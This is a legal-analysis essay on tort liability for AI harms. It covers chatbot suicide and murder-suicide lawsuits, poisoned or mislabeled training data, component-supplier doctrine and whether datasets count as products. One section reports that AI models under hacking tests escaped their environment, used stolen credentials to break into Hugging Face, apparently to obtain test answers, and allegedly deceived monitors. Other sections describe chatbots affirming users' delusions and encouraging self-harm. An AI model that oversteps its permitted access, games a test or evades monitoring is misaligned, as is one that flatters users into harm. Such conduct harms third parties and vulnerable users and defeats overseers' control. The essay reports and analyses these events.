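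A developer would have a stronger defense if the attack came after its last chance to inspect the data. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), someone had put cyanide in Tylenol capsules after they left the manufacturer, and a woman died. A federal judge ruled for the company, whose packaging had several features to resist tampering. The developer in the example is in a weaker position because it had the false pages before training began. Its position would be closer to the manufacturer's if the attacker had hidden the harmful influence in data that looked innocent even to a careful inspector.

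### Dangerous knowledge and the Florida State shooting

Accurate instructions for a nerve agent hurt nobody unless a user decides to follow them. Two groups of older cases point in different directions.

In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), two teenagers stole chemicals from a school where they worked and left them in bushes, and an eight-year-old who found them was badly burned. New York's highest court held the school board liable. The chemicals should have been secured because someone might take them, so the theft did not excuse the board.

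Federal appeals courts ruled the other way, in favor of companies that made ingredients of the bombs used in Oklahoma City in 1995 and at the World Trade Center in 1993. In the New York case, the Port Authority argued that the manufacturers could have made their fertilizer harder to detonate. The court found that they owed no duty and that the bombers' acts were a superseding cause. The bombers had to turn fertilizer, which has an ordinary use, into a bomb.

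Complete weapon instructions in a public chatbot look more like the school's chemicals, because they have little ordinary use there and the user doesn't have to alter anything. General chemistry is more like fertilizer. A developer that removed the instructions and added reasonable safeguards could also argue that it took proper care, even if a determined user got around the safeguards.

Cause in fact may be the larger obstacle. If the attacker could have found the same instructions with a short web search, the attack might have happened without the model. Removing the instructions from the training data might not have prevented it either, since models can sometimes reconstruct a fact after researchers delete the sentences that support it. The plaintiff would need evidence of what the attacker tried before using the chatbot and what the chatbot's answers added.

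In the Florida State University suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who carried out the mass shooting there in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting. No ruling on that request had been reported by early December 2026. The reported claim is closest to one about design, since it concerns the chatbot's encouragement and does not depend on weapon instructions in training data.

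OpenAI treats itself as a bystander in its argument about a duty to warn. Courts rarely require bystanders to stop a crime, although California's *Tarasoff* decision (1976) requires a therapist to take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. A claim that the chatbot encouraged the gunman fits section 19 better, because it accuses OpenAI of increasing the danger through its own product. OpenAI also describes the harm narrowly when it claims that it could not have known the gunman's plan. The plaintiff can answer that some users will predictably discuss violence with a chatbot, but she must still connect the chatbot's answers to the gunman's decision to shoot.

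### Agreement, delusion and suicide

A company whose model has learned to agree with users can't easily argue that a user's reaction was independent of its product. If raters rewarded agreement and the model then endorsed a paranoid belief, the user's growing conviction is, in the language of section 442, a "normal result" of that training. The suicide rule may still protect the company, depending on whether the exception for mental illness applies. That exception fits fairly well when the chatbot deepened the user's delusions, but poorly when the user planned his death calmly.

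In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a traveling disc jockey, and teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because its contest had encouraged the recklessness. But in *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), where a young man had shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's songs, a California appeals court ruled that free speech protected Osbourne and his record company, and that they could not have foreseen the suicide. A chatbot that answers one user's messages about suicide is closer to the radio contest, because it responds to what that user has just written, while a record is the same for everybody.

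The best-known suit is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025. According to Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, they allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods of suicide, offered to help draft a suicide note and told him that he didn't owe his parents survival. The parents mainly blame ChatGPT's design. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they allege OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

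OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a filing in which the company argued that Adam had reported suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, reports that OpenAI also argued that his misuse of the platform caused his actions.

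The earlier suicidal thoughts are serious evidence about cause in fact, but they don't settle it. Ayanian notes that California's test is whether the defendant's carelessness was a substantial factor, and more than one factor can be substantial. The 100 referrals could help either side. They show that a safeguard worked, but also suggest that the system detected the danger many times while the conversations continued. The misuse argument is weaker, because a teenager confiding suicidal thoughts is one of the situations a self-harm safeguard is meant to address.

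Adam died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update it later withdrew, so his death cannot be blamed on that update. Earlier training could also have rewarded agreement, but his parents would need separate evidence of that.

*Raine* is now part of the coordinated *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which Judge Ethan Schulman oversees. The group has grown from about a dozen suits to 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). At a July hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number to reach 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The parties are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and no decision on causation had been reported by early December 2026.

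The newer complaints are also mainly about design. One involves Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. The Focal reports his family's claim that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticized the deaths of ancient Stoics and helped him schedule posts to appear after his own death. Other plaintiffs focus more on the decision to release the model. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents several families, calls the death of a user named Joshua a foreseeable consequence of rushing GPT-4o to market without meaningful safety testing. As with the dosing tool, causation is easier to prove when plaintiffs blame the release, but carelessness is harder to prove.

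*Lyons v. OpenAI*, in federal court in San Francisco, arose after Stein-Erik Soelberg, a man with paranoid delusions, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. His estate alleges that over several months ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was plotting against him, and that neither would have died without his "relationship" with the chatbot. The estate blames GPT-4o's design and the lack of warnings, and alleges that OpenAI rushed or ignored its own safety procedures when it released the model. Adams's estate is suing separately in state court.

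OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the case or pause it because of the state suit, and he refused on April 13, 2026. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that whether the model encouraged violence in a way that caused Adams's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide, and that OpenAI might have known of one risk and not the other. The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death, and OpenAI's request concerned where the dispute should proceed.

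The distinction matters because different rules apply to the two deaths, even though both claims involve the same conversations. For Adams's death, a court would consider whether Soelberg's crime was among the hazards that made the design careless. For his own death, it would also have to consider the suicide rule. His estate could argue that he was too deluded to control his actions, but the more ill he was before he used ChatGPT, the easier it is for OpenAI to blame the illness. An old tort principle limits OpenAI's argument by requiring a defendant to take the victim as it finds him. A vulnerable person can therefore recover for an injury that someone tougher would have escaped, but must still prove that the defendant's conduct made a difference.

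### The Hugging Face break-in

California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in involves no intervening human criminal. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, explains that the models had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test environment or enter another company's servers. They got out and used stolen credentials, among other methods, to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to their test.

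California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it created a public nuisance, a wrong against the community as a whole, and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes his allegation that OpenAI "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models" that deceive monitors and attack third parties. Bonta mentions training, but he mainly faults OpenAI for developing and testing the models without adequate safeguards. The models escaped during a test, so a decision to release them to the public was not the immediate cause. As reported, his allegations don't include any claim that specific training data was faulty.

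On causation, the state argues that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta called it the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and one of 80 known incidents (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). OpenAI has responded publicly that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That response undermines any defense that the problem was unforeseeable, though it may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue.

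OpenAI would also struggle to argue that its own models were a superseding cause, because a model is not a legal person that a court could hold responsible in the company's place. In early December, less than three weeks after the suit was filed, no court had ruled on these arguments.

### Several causes of one injury: *K.G.M. v. Meta*

No jury has yet decided what part a chatbot played in a user's psychological harm, but the social media verdict in *K.G.M. v. Meta* gives some idea of how one might. The plaintiff, Kaley, started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She claimed that features such as autoplay and infinite scroll had addicted her and worsened her mental health.

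Meta and Google offered the jury other explanations for the plaintiff's harm. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) recounts their evidence of verbal and physical abuse by her mother, her father's departure when she was 3, and medical records in which social media had only a small role. The jurors did not have to choose a single cause, and they found by 10 votes to 2 that the companies were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her.

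The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, with 70 percent assigned to Meta and 30 percent to Google, and another $3 million as punishment. The percentages divide responsibility between the companies and don't measure how much of the plaintiff's illness came from her childhood. Two jurors said they based the total on what an average person might earn, what she had been through and the work she can do now. The verdict therefore offers little guidance on how to separate an old injury from a new one.

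Kaley's case helps the ChatGPT plaintiffs most in answering the argument that earlier troubles rule out a later cause. It is less useful on suicide, because Kaley survived and the jury never had to consider whether suicide was a superseding act. The distinction between design and content could also cause difficulty. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict in June 2026, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content" (quoted in The American Bazaar, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). The court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. A chatbot's tendency to agree reaches the user only through its words, so a jury could hardly ignore them. A plaintiff could present the tendency as a design feature by showing that it appears across many subjects and by comparing the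 model with a version trained on different ratings.

Meta filed its notice of appeal in early July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal the following week. No appeals court ruling had been reported by early December. In August, Meta reached a roughly $18 billion settlement with more than 40 state attorneys general. The settlement does not directly affect individual suits, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), so Kaley's award still depends on the appeals.

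## When suppliers of parts and raw materials are liable

Most of those who act after a data vendor sells its records are companies that build something out of them, rather than criminals or people in crisis. American product liability law has a special rule for sellers in this position, which courts developed in cases about valves, chains, plastics and chemicals. It usually protects a component supplier, meaning a seller of a part or raw material that another party builds into a finished product. No court has yet applied the rule to training data, and the leading decision on a language model came before anyone had presented evidence.

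### The rule and the reasons for it

Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability makes a component supplier liable in two situations. In the first, the component is itself defective and the defect causes the harm. The maker of a flawed tire that bursts on a new truck is liable, as is a company that sells a contaminated ingredient to a food manufacturer.

In the second situation, the component itself is not defective. The supplier is still liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and the defect caused the harm. Otherwise the supplier is not liable, even if the accident could not have happened without the component.

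The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), after finding that every court to consider such a rule had accepted it. McArthur Davis worked on a line of metal presses in a Memphis microwave oven factory. Komatsu made the presses, and each had a light beam across its front that stopped the line if anything crossed it. On the last press, a robot stood in the path of the beam, so the line could run only with the beam switched off. Davis was reaching into that press to remove a piece of scrap when a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. His own expert criticized the layout of the line, not the press. A federal trial judge ruled for Komatsu, and a federal appeals court then asked the Tennessee court to clarify state law. The Tennessee court did not decide who should win.

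The same decision adopted the Restatement's explanation of substantial participation. A supplier participates if, at the manufacturer's invitation, it designs a part specifically for the finished product or helps change the product to fit the part, or if it plays a large role in choosing the part. Making a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it is not enough. By this standard, a vendor that helps a developer decide which medical records a dosing tool needs may have participated in designing the tool, but a vendor that just sells records from a catalog has not.

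Courts justify the rule by reasoning that the manufacturer knows what it is building and for whom, and decides on the design. A supplier could review that design only by hiring experts in every customer's line of business. In one case that the Tennessee Supreme Court cites, a company sold a chain to a manufacturer that used it in a machine for cleaning chitterlings, and the machine injured a worker's hand. To prevent such accidents, a chain company would need to understand meat processing and every other industry that uses chains.

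### The Teflon jaw implants

The best-known test of the rule involved implants that a company called Vitek made to replace part of the jaw joint. Vitek made them from a spongy material called Proplast and covered one side of each with a Teflon film from DuPont. The film broke into particles, and patients suffered pain and damage to the surrounding bone. Vitek went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided about 280 of their cases together in *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996).

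DuPont knew about the danger by 1967, when it wrote to the hospital where Homsy worked that it did not make Teflon for medical use. It also warned that in published studies, Teflon implants had worn badly and tended to disintegrate in joints that bear weight. DuPont would not fill the order until the hospital signed a disclaimer. Homsy replied that he knew the studies and that later research had solved the problem. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the implants in 1983 and ordered them off the market in 1991.

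DuPont won by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the film was a sound material with many safe uses, from pipe insulation to solar collectors, and that Vitek had erred by putting it in a jaw. Each implant sold for at least $50 and contained only a few cents' worth of DuPont's materials. The patients argued that DuPont could have foreseen this use, but the majority held that foreseeability was irrelevant when the component was safe. It applied the same reasoning to their negligence claims, even though foreseeability normally matters a great deal in negligence. The majority recognized exceptions for a part specially designed for a particular use and for a supplier with some control over the final design.

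The dissenting judge would have let a jury decide what DuPont knew. He reasoned that the rule exists because suppliers can't be expected to research every use of their products, and DuPont needed no further research. This is a good answer to the majority's argument about cost, but DuPont had also told an expert buyer what it knew. The trial judge had treated that warning as a second ground for ruling for DuPont, and it is probably the better one. A vendor that knows a developer will use adult dosing records to build a children's tool, and doesn't mention the danger, could cite the majority's opinion but couldn't claim, as DuPont could, to have warned an expert buyer.

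DuPont announced that it would stop selling raw materials to makers of permanent implants, despite its success in court. The Gray Sheet's *DuPont* reports that an Oregon jury awarded one patient, Judy Hoyt, $468,000 because the company had failed to warn consumers. By DuPont's count, courts had dismissed 71 other suits over Vitek's products, and an Oregon appeals court later ruled for the company in Hoyt's case too.

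Congress responded with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. Its findings, now in the U.S. Code, describe a threatened shortage of materials for lifesaving devices and the need for a quick way to dismiss unwarranted suits. According to MD+DI's *Good News About Biomaterials, But* (1998), a supplier can be dismissed from a case if its materials met the specifications in its contract with the device maker. The Act does not protect negligent suppliers. The FDA's *Guidance for the Implementation of the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* explains that the Act covers only parts and materials for implanted devices, so the vendor in the dosing case could not use it. Data vendors might ask for a similar law, but they would need evidence that lawsuits were driving suppliers away, as implant makers had when DuPont withdrew.

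### Parts made to order and dangers that others add

Labelers usually work from someone else's instructions, so *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996) is an important case for them. A worker at a coffee plant was burned when a tank in the decaffeination system overflowed. The tank's manufacturer had followed the specifications it received, which did not include certain safety devices. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer because the tank was not dangerous until the coffee producer built it into a larger system.

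A labeling firm could cite *Zaza* if its client had told it to record every dose in milliliters and that instruction was wrong for the client's tool. The firm in the dosing example could not rely on the case, because it marked the wrong unit by mistake. Courts make an exception for instructions so obviously dangerous that a competent builder would refuse to follow them. That exception might cover an instruction to mark absurd doses as correct.

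Two asbestos cases deal with the reverse situation, in which a company sells a sound product and somebody else adds the dangerous part. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), a sailor developed mesothelioma after working around pumps and valves on an aircraft carrier. The asbestos he breathed came from insulation and replacement parts made by other companies. The California Supreme Court held that the makers of the pumps and valves were not liable for other companies' products just because they could foresee the use of asbestos. They would be liable only if their own product had contributed substantially to the harm, or if they had participated substantially in creating a harmful combination of products.

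The US Supreme Court was less protective of manufacturers in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), which also involved sailors and asbestos. The manufacturers had delivered their equipment without asbestos, but it needed asbestos insulation or parts to work as intended. The Court held, by six votes to three, that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires the added part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to believe that users will realize this. The Court rejected a broader duty based on foreseeability alone. The ruling governs only maritime cases, although state courts may find its reasoning persuasive.

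The two decisions could lead to different results for a base-model developer. Suppose a sound model can't answer questions about doses until a hospital fine-tunes it on its own records, and the developer knows that such records often contain unit errors. Under *O'Neil*, the developer could probably attribute any harm to the hospital's data. Under *DeVries*, it would have to warn the hospital unless it had reason to think the model's users would understand the danger.

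The component rule also doesn't apply when the raw material hurts someone directly. In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties* (2016), a foundry worker alleged that fumes and dust from metals, plaster and minerals had scarred his lungs. The suppliers argued that they had only sold raw materials to his employer. The California Supreme Court let his claim proceed because the materials had allegedly injured him while the foundry was using them as the suppliers intended, and no finished product was involved. By analogy, a vendor could not rely on the rule if a developer's employee suffered psychological harm from reviewing abusive images in a dataset. The employee would still face the usual limits on claims for emotional harm.

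### Relying on an informed buyer

A supplier may also argue that it could trust its buyer to deal with the danger. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite, a particularly dangerous form of asbestos, to the pipe manufacturer Johns-Manville. William Webb later handled the pipes at work and developed mesothelioma. Special Electric argued that it did not need to warn Johns-Manville because Johns-Manville already knew so much about asbestos.

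The California Supreme Court accepted the defense on two conditions. The supplier must have warned the buyer, or the buyer must have been sophisticated enough that it knew or should have known of the particular danger. The supplier must also have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would be exposed. Whether reliance is reasonable depends on how serious the danger was, how likely the buyer was to pass on a warning, and whether the supplier could practicably have warned those people itself. The broker lost because the evidence did not establish that it had relied on Johns-Manville in this way. There was also evidence that one of its salespeople had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other asbestos, when the opposite was true.

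In the dosing case, the data vendor would have trouble with the first condition. A base-model developer is an expert buyer and knows that large datasets contain mistakes, but that doesn't mean it knows nobody checked the units in the children's records. Most of its expertise is in training models, and the danger here is pharmaceutical. The vendor could remove this difficulty with one sentence in its sales documents saying that the units were not checked.

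The second condition fits training data poorly. A worker who knows that a pipe contains asbestos can wear a mask, but a nurse who learns that some training records may have the wrong unit still doesn't know which answers to distrust. The warning is useful mainly to the developer, which can screen the records before training. The vendor also can't realistically warn the nurse directly, because it doesn't know which companies will build on the model. A court adapting *Webb* to data should therefore focus more on what the vendor told the developer than on whether a warning reached the clinic.

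The defense applies only to the claim that the supplier failed to warn. If the records themselves are defective, a warning doesn't automatically excuse the vendor. It may still help, because records sold openly as raw and unchecked are harder to call defective than the same records sold as verified.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered the component rule in an AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with bots that play characters, in April 2023, when he was 14. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months and believed he was in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the character. Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders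 and Google.

Google had not released the app, so Garcia's claim against it depended on what it had contributed. The app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model trained on human dialogue and stories. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees also worried that users would read too much meaning into the model's words. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November and started Character Technologies. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app "was invented and initially built at Google".

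Garcia also relied on the companies' later dealings. In May 2023 they became partners, and Google Cloud supplied the specialized chips that ran the startup's model. She alleged that without those chips the app "wouldn't be a product". In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal that included a license to the startup's model, and it rehired both founders.

Google asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the claim because Garcia had not identified any Google part inside the app. Although Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, she rejected one version of the theory. If Garcia meant only that the startup had used technology similar to the LaMDA technology that Google had made public, then Google had not supplied a component. Conway cited a case in which a brand-name drug company did not count as the supplier of generic drug makers' labels, even though they had copied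 its label.

She accepted the rest. Garcia had alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that its cloud services were necessary to build and maintain the app. The judge thought this supported the claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led Sewell to attach too much meaning to its output. Garcia did not base this claim on errors in the training data, although LaMDA's training on human dialogue might help explain the manner.

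The reasoning about cloud services is the weakest part of the order. Under the Restatement's explanation, providing technical services for a component is not by itself substantial participation. The judge also had to distinguish an earlier Florida decision in favor of a company that had designed car seats with Saturn, the carmaker that installed them. It is hard to see why renting out chips should count more toward substantial participation than designing a seat with the carmaker. The allegation that Google built the underlying model is much stronger, because a model, unlike a data center, is part of the finished app.

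The judge also allowed a second claim against Google, for aiding and abetting, which doesn't depend on the component rule. Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew the startup was distributing a defective product and gave the startup substantial help. The judge found the internal warnings about LaMDA sufficient at this stage. She contrasted Google's services, which she described as tailored to the startup's needs, with those in a 2023 US Supreme Court case, where Twitter had offered the same general services to everyone, including terrorists. Under that distinction, a vendor that prepared custom data for a tool it knew to be dangerous would probably be more exposed to this kind of claim than one that sold the same dataset to every customer.

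Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. Its spokesperson told Law360 that Google and Character.AI were entirely separate and that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). In July 2025 the court refused to certify an early appeal, according to the National Law Review.

The law professor Eric Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the order could expose any company that lets others build on its model to strict liability for whatever they make. Such companies might then stop licensing their models and offer only their own products. The order doesn't go that far, because Garcia described a much closer relationship than a developer has with an ordinary customer. But Goldman's concern has some basis. If a court decided that a humanlike manner was a defect in the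 model itself, section 5 would make the developer liable for the resulting harm even if it took no part in designing the customer's product.

Goldman also expected the facts to look different once Google could present evidence, for instance about safety measures that either company took after 2021, but the case settled first. A court filing of January 7, 2026 disclosed the settlement with the startup, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle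 lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Other plaintiffs can cite the order as an example, but no court has to follow it, and no jury heard the theory.

### How far training data resembles a raw material

A dataset or base model, like Teflon, can be adapted to many uses. The same medical text can help train a dosing tool, a billing assistant or a spelling checker, and its seller can't study all of those uses. If courts treat data as a product, which is uncertain, the component rule would often make sense for data vendors.

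The rule would protect data vendors best when their data are accurate but wrong for the buyer's purpose. The collection of skin photographs taken almost entirely from pale-skinned patients is an example. Every diagnosis in it is correct, and a developer could safely use it to teach a model the names of skin diseases. But a developer that uses it to build a melanoma test for everyone makes the same mistake as Vitek, which used a sound material in a product it didn't suit. The vendor might lose its protection if it had assembled and advertised the photographs specifically for such a test, because the rule has an exception for specially designed parts.

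The mislabeled dosing records belong in the other category, with the contaminated ingredient, because they are wrong for any purpose that depends on the unit. The vendor might argue that training transforms its records beyond recognition. In the Teflon case, the dissenting judge did distinguish the film from a Teflon resin that changed substantially after it left DuPont. But the error was in the dosing records before training, and training carried it into the model.

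The comparison is weakest where the rule assumes that the buyer is better able than the supplier to find the danger. Vitek could test a sheet of film, and Homsy had read the same studies as DuPont. But a developer who sees a dose in milliliters can't tell what the hospital originally wrote without the hospital's files.

Data generated by another model make the problem worse. The owl experiments suggest that such data could harm the few buyers whose base model matches the one that wrote the data and leave the rest unaffected. In that respect the data resemble Teflon, but the buyer could not discover the danger by inspecting them. It would need to know which model produced them, and the vendor might be the only party that could tell it. Courts could keep the component rule for these vendors and still require them to disclose where their data came from. Disclosure would take little effort and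 would not require the vendor to understand the buyer's product.

A developer also can't remove a bad dataset from a trained model the way a mechanic replaces a tire. Deleting the file leaves the model unchanged, retraining is expensive, and further training on correct answers may remove only part of the damage. Prevention therefore matters more for training data than for most components. This equally supports holding vendors to the accuracy they promise and expecting developers to check samples before training, rather than letting either rely on the other to check.

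### Factors for the AI value chain

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* treats pre-labeled data as a component of an AI system and draws on these cases to propose its five factors. Three of them follow the existing rule fairly closely. One is the parties' relative expertise, which was among the Teflon majority's reasons, since Vitek was better placed to judge whether the film was safe in a jaw. Another is the setting in which the system operates, which the finished-product maker usually knows best. The third is each party's level of participation in the harmful outcome. It resembles the Restatement's test of substantial participation but is broader, because a labeler can contribute to an outcome without helping to design anything.

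The other two factors would change more. The first is whether the supplier should have foreseen the specific use and its risks, which the Eighth Circuit treated as irrelevant when the component was safe. The second is the stage at which a precaution would have been most efficient. This factor could put responsibility on a vendor even when the finished-product maker had more expertise, simply because an error was cheaper to fix before training.

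In the skin example, most of the factors favor holding the developer liable. It knows medicine and its patients, it chose to offer the test to people with dark skin, and it could have counted the photographs of dark skin before training. The vendor's liability depends on foreseeability. If the vendor knew that the buyer was building a melanoma test for the general public, it should have foreseen the risk. A court using these factors might then hold the vendor partly liable, whereas the Teflon majority would have dismissed the claim. The article does not rank its factors, so two judges could weigh the vendor's knowledge differently and reach opposite results on the same facts.

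In a report commissioned by Mozilla (2025), the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila proposes that companies along the chain share responsibility when a claimant can show that they were at fault, and that claimants get easier access to evidence and a lighter or reversed burden of proof. Stricter liability would apply only in some cases. An advantage of this approach is that a court could ask whether a data vendor had checked what it promised to check and told the buyer what it knew, without first deciding whether a dataset is more like a sheet of Teflon or a bad tire.

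## Data vendors and labelers

Whether a dataset is more like a raw material, such as Teflon, or a defective component, such as a bad tire, matters only if the dataset counts as a product. Courts have usually refused to hold publishers strictly liable for wrong information. The main exception is for navigation charts, and labeled datasets have much in common with these charts.

### Charts for pilots

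Jeppesen & Company sold charts that show pilots how to approach an airport using only their instruments. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) designs each approach and publishes its headings, distances and minimum altitudes in a table, which Jeppesen converted into a drawing.

In 1964 a Bonanza Airlines plane crashed on its way into Las Vegas, killing everyone on board. The numbers on the crew's Jeppesen chart were all correct, but the chart had two drawings of the same size, one covering 15 miles and the other 3. The trial judge found that the crew had assumed both used the same scale. They therefore thought they could fly at 3,100 feet when they were still 15 miles out, where the minimum was 6,000. In *Aetna Casualty and Surety Company v. Jeppesen & Company* (1981), Judge Merrill upheld the finding that the chart was a defective product, because Jeppesen had added the drawings to the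 FAA's data. He also held that the crew had been careless to ignore the printed numbers, and he ordered the trial judge to divide the damages again.

A dataset could have a similar fault. Suppose every dose in it is correct, but a column headed "dose" holds milligrams in some files and milliliters in others. The vendor chose that misleading format. A developer whose engineers ignored a note explaining the column would be in much the same position as the crew.

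In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), part of the error came from the government's own data. A cargo plane flew into a mountain near Cold Bay, Alaska, killing all six people aboard. An FAA employee had designed the approach with an outer path that kept planes above 8,000 feet, but a superior removed that path before publication. Jeppesen's chart followed the published version. A jury awarded $11.63 million against Jeppesen, which argued on appeal that it had no control over the government's procedure. The federal appeals court answered that the company had "both the ability to detect an error and a mechanism for seeking corrections", a passage Judge Futey later quoted in *Jeppesen Sanderson, Inc. v. United States*.

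By the same reasoning, a vendor of medical records could not escape liability just by blaming the hospital that wrote them. Checking someone else's data can also catch errors. Aviation Safety describes an error that stayed on the government's chart for an approach at Leesburg through four editions but never appeared on Jeppesen's version, probably because Jeppesen's software checked for inconsistencies.

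Classifying something as a product can decide a case. A Jeppesen chart for an airport in upstate New York left out the highest hill nearby, and a plane crashed into that hill. The jury found that the crew had been careless and Jeppesen had not. Justice Gates still ordered a new trial in *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (1985), because the jury had never considered whether the chart was defective. A vendor that took reasonable care with its dataset could likewise defeat a negligence claim but lose on product liability.

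### The mushroom guide

Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), Judge Sneed ruled for the publisher. He reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not, and that liability without fault could deter people from sharing ideas. The plaintiffs compared the book to an aeronautical chart. Sneed answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was like a book on how to use such a tool.

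A set of labeled dosing records seems closer to the chart. It consists of technical data that the buyer feeds to a machine, and nobody reads it for its ideas. Sneed suggested that software that fails to work as designed might belong with the compass. Free speech is also a weaker concern when only a training program processes the records.

There are still reasonable arguments against treating training data as a product. Sneed cited a decision in favor of the publisher of a nursing textbook, after a student hurt herself with a remedy she had read in it. A defendant in the dosing case would argue that information misled the nurse too. The Restatement (Third) acknowledges that courts have treated charts as products but states that it is better to treat a false chart as a misrepresentation. Much training data is also unlike a chart. A collection of novels, essays and forum posts consists of ideas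 and expression, and a court that followed *Winter* would almost certainly refuse to call its contents a product. The dosing records could plausibly count as a product, but no court has yet decided whether a training dataset is one.

How a vendor sells its data may matter as much as what the data contain. Gates quoted an earlier federal decision that stressed the mass production of Jeppesen's charts and contrasted the charts with data supplied under "individually-tailored service arrangements". A vendor that sells the same dosing records to every customer resembles Jeppesen, while a firm that labels one client's files probably provides a service. This distinction partly offsets the component supplier rule, under which custom work can increase a supplier's exposure to liability. A custom labeler may have helped design the finished tool without selling a product, in which case the family would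 have to prove negligence.

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, proposes new law to avoid the classification problem for fine-tuning. It would create an "independent data liability regime" and impose duties to keep records and disclose risks.

### Carelessly supplying false information

*Winter* also rejected the negligence claim, holding that a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts. The vendor in the dosing case would cite that holding, but it commissioned the unit labels and so did more than distribute someone else's work. Sneed also noted that a publisher can take on the burden of checking, and he distinguished a case in which a magazine had examined a product and given it the Good Housekeeping seal. A vendor that advertises its records as "verified by clinicians" has made a very similar endorsement.

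Section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts offers the family a more direct route. Under it, someone who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical harm that results when another person reasonably relies on it. The injured person can be a third party, if the supplier should have expected the reliance to endanger that person. Failing to check the information's accuracy can count as carelessness.

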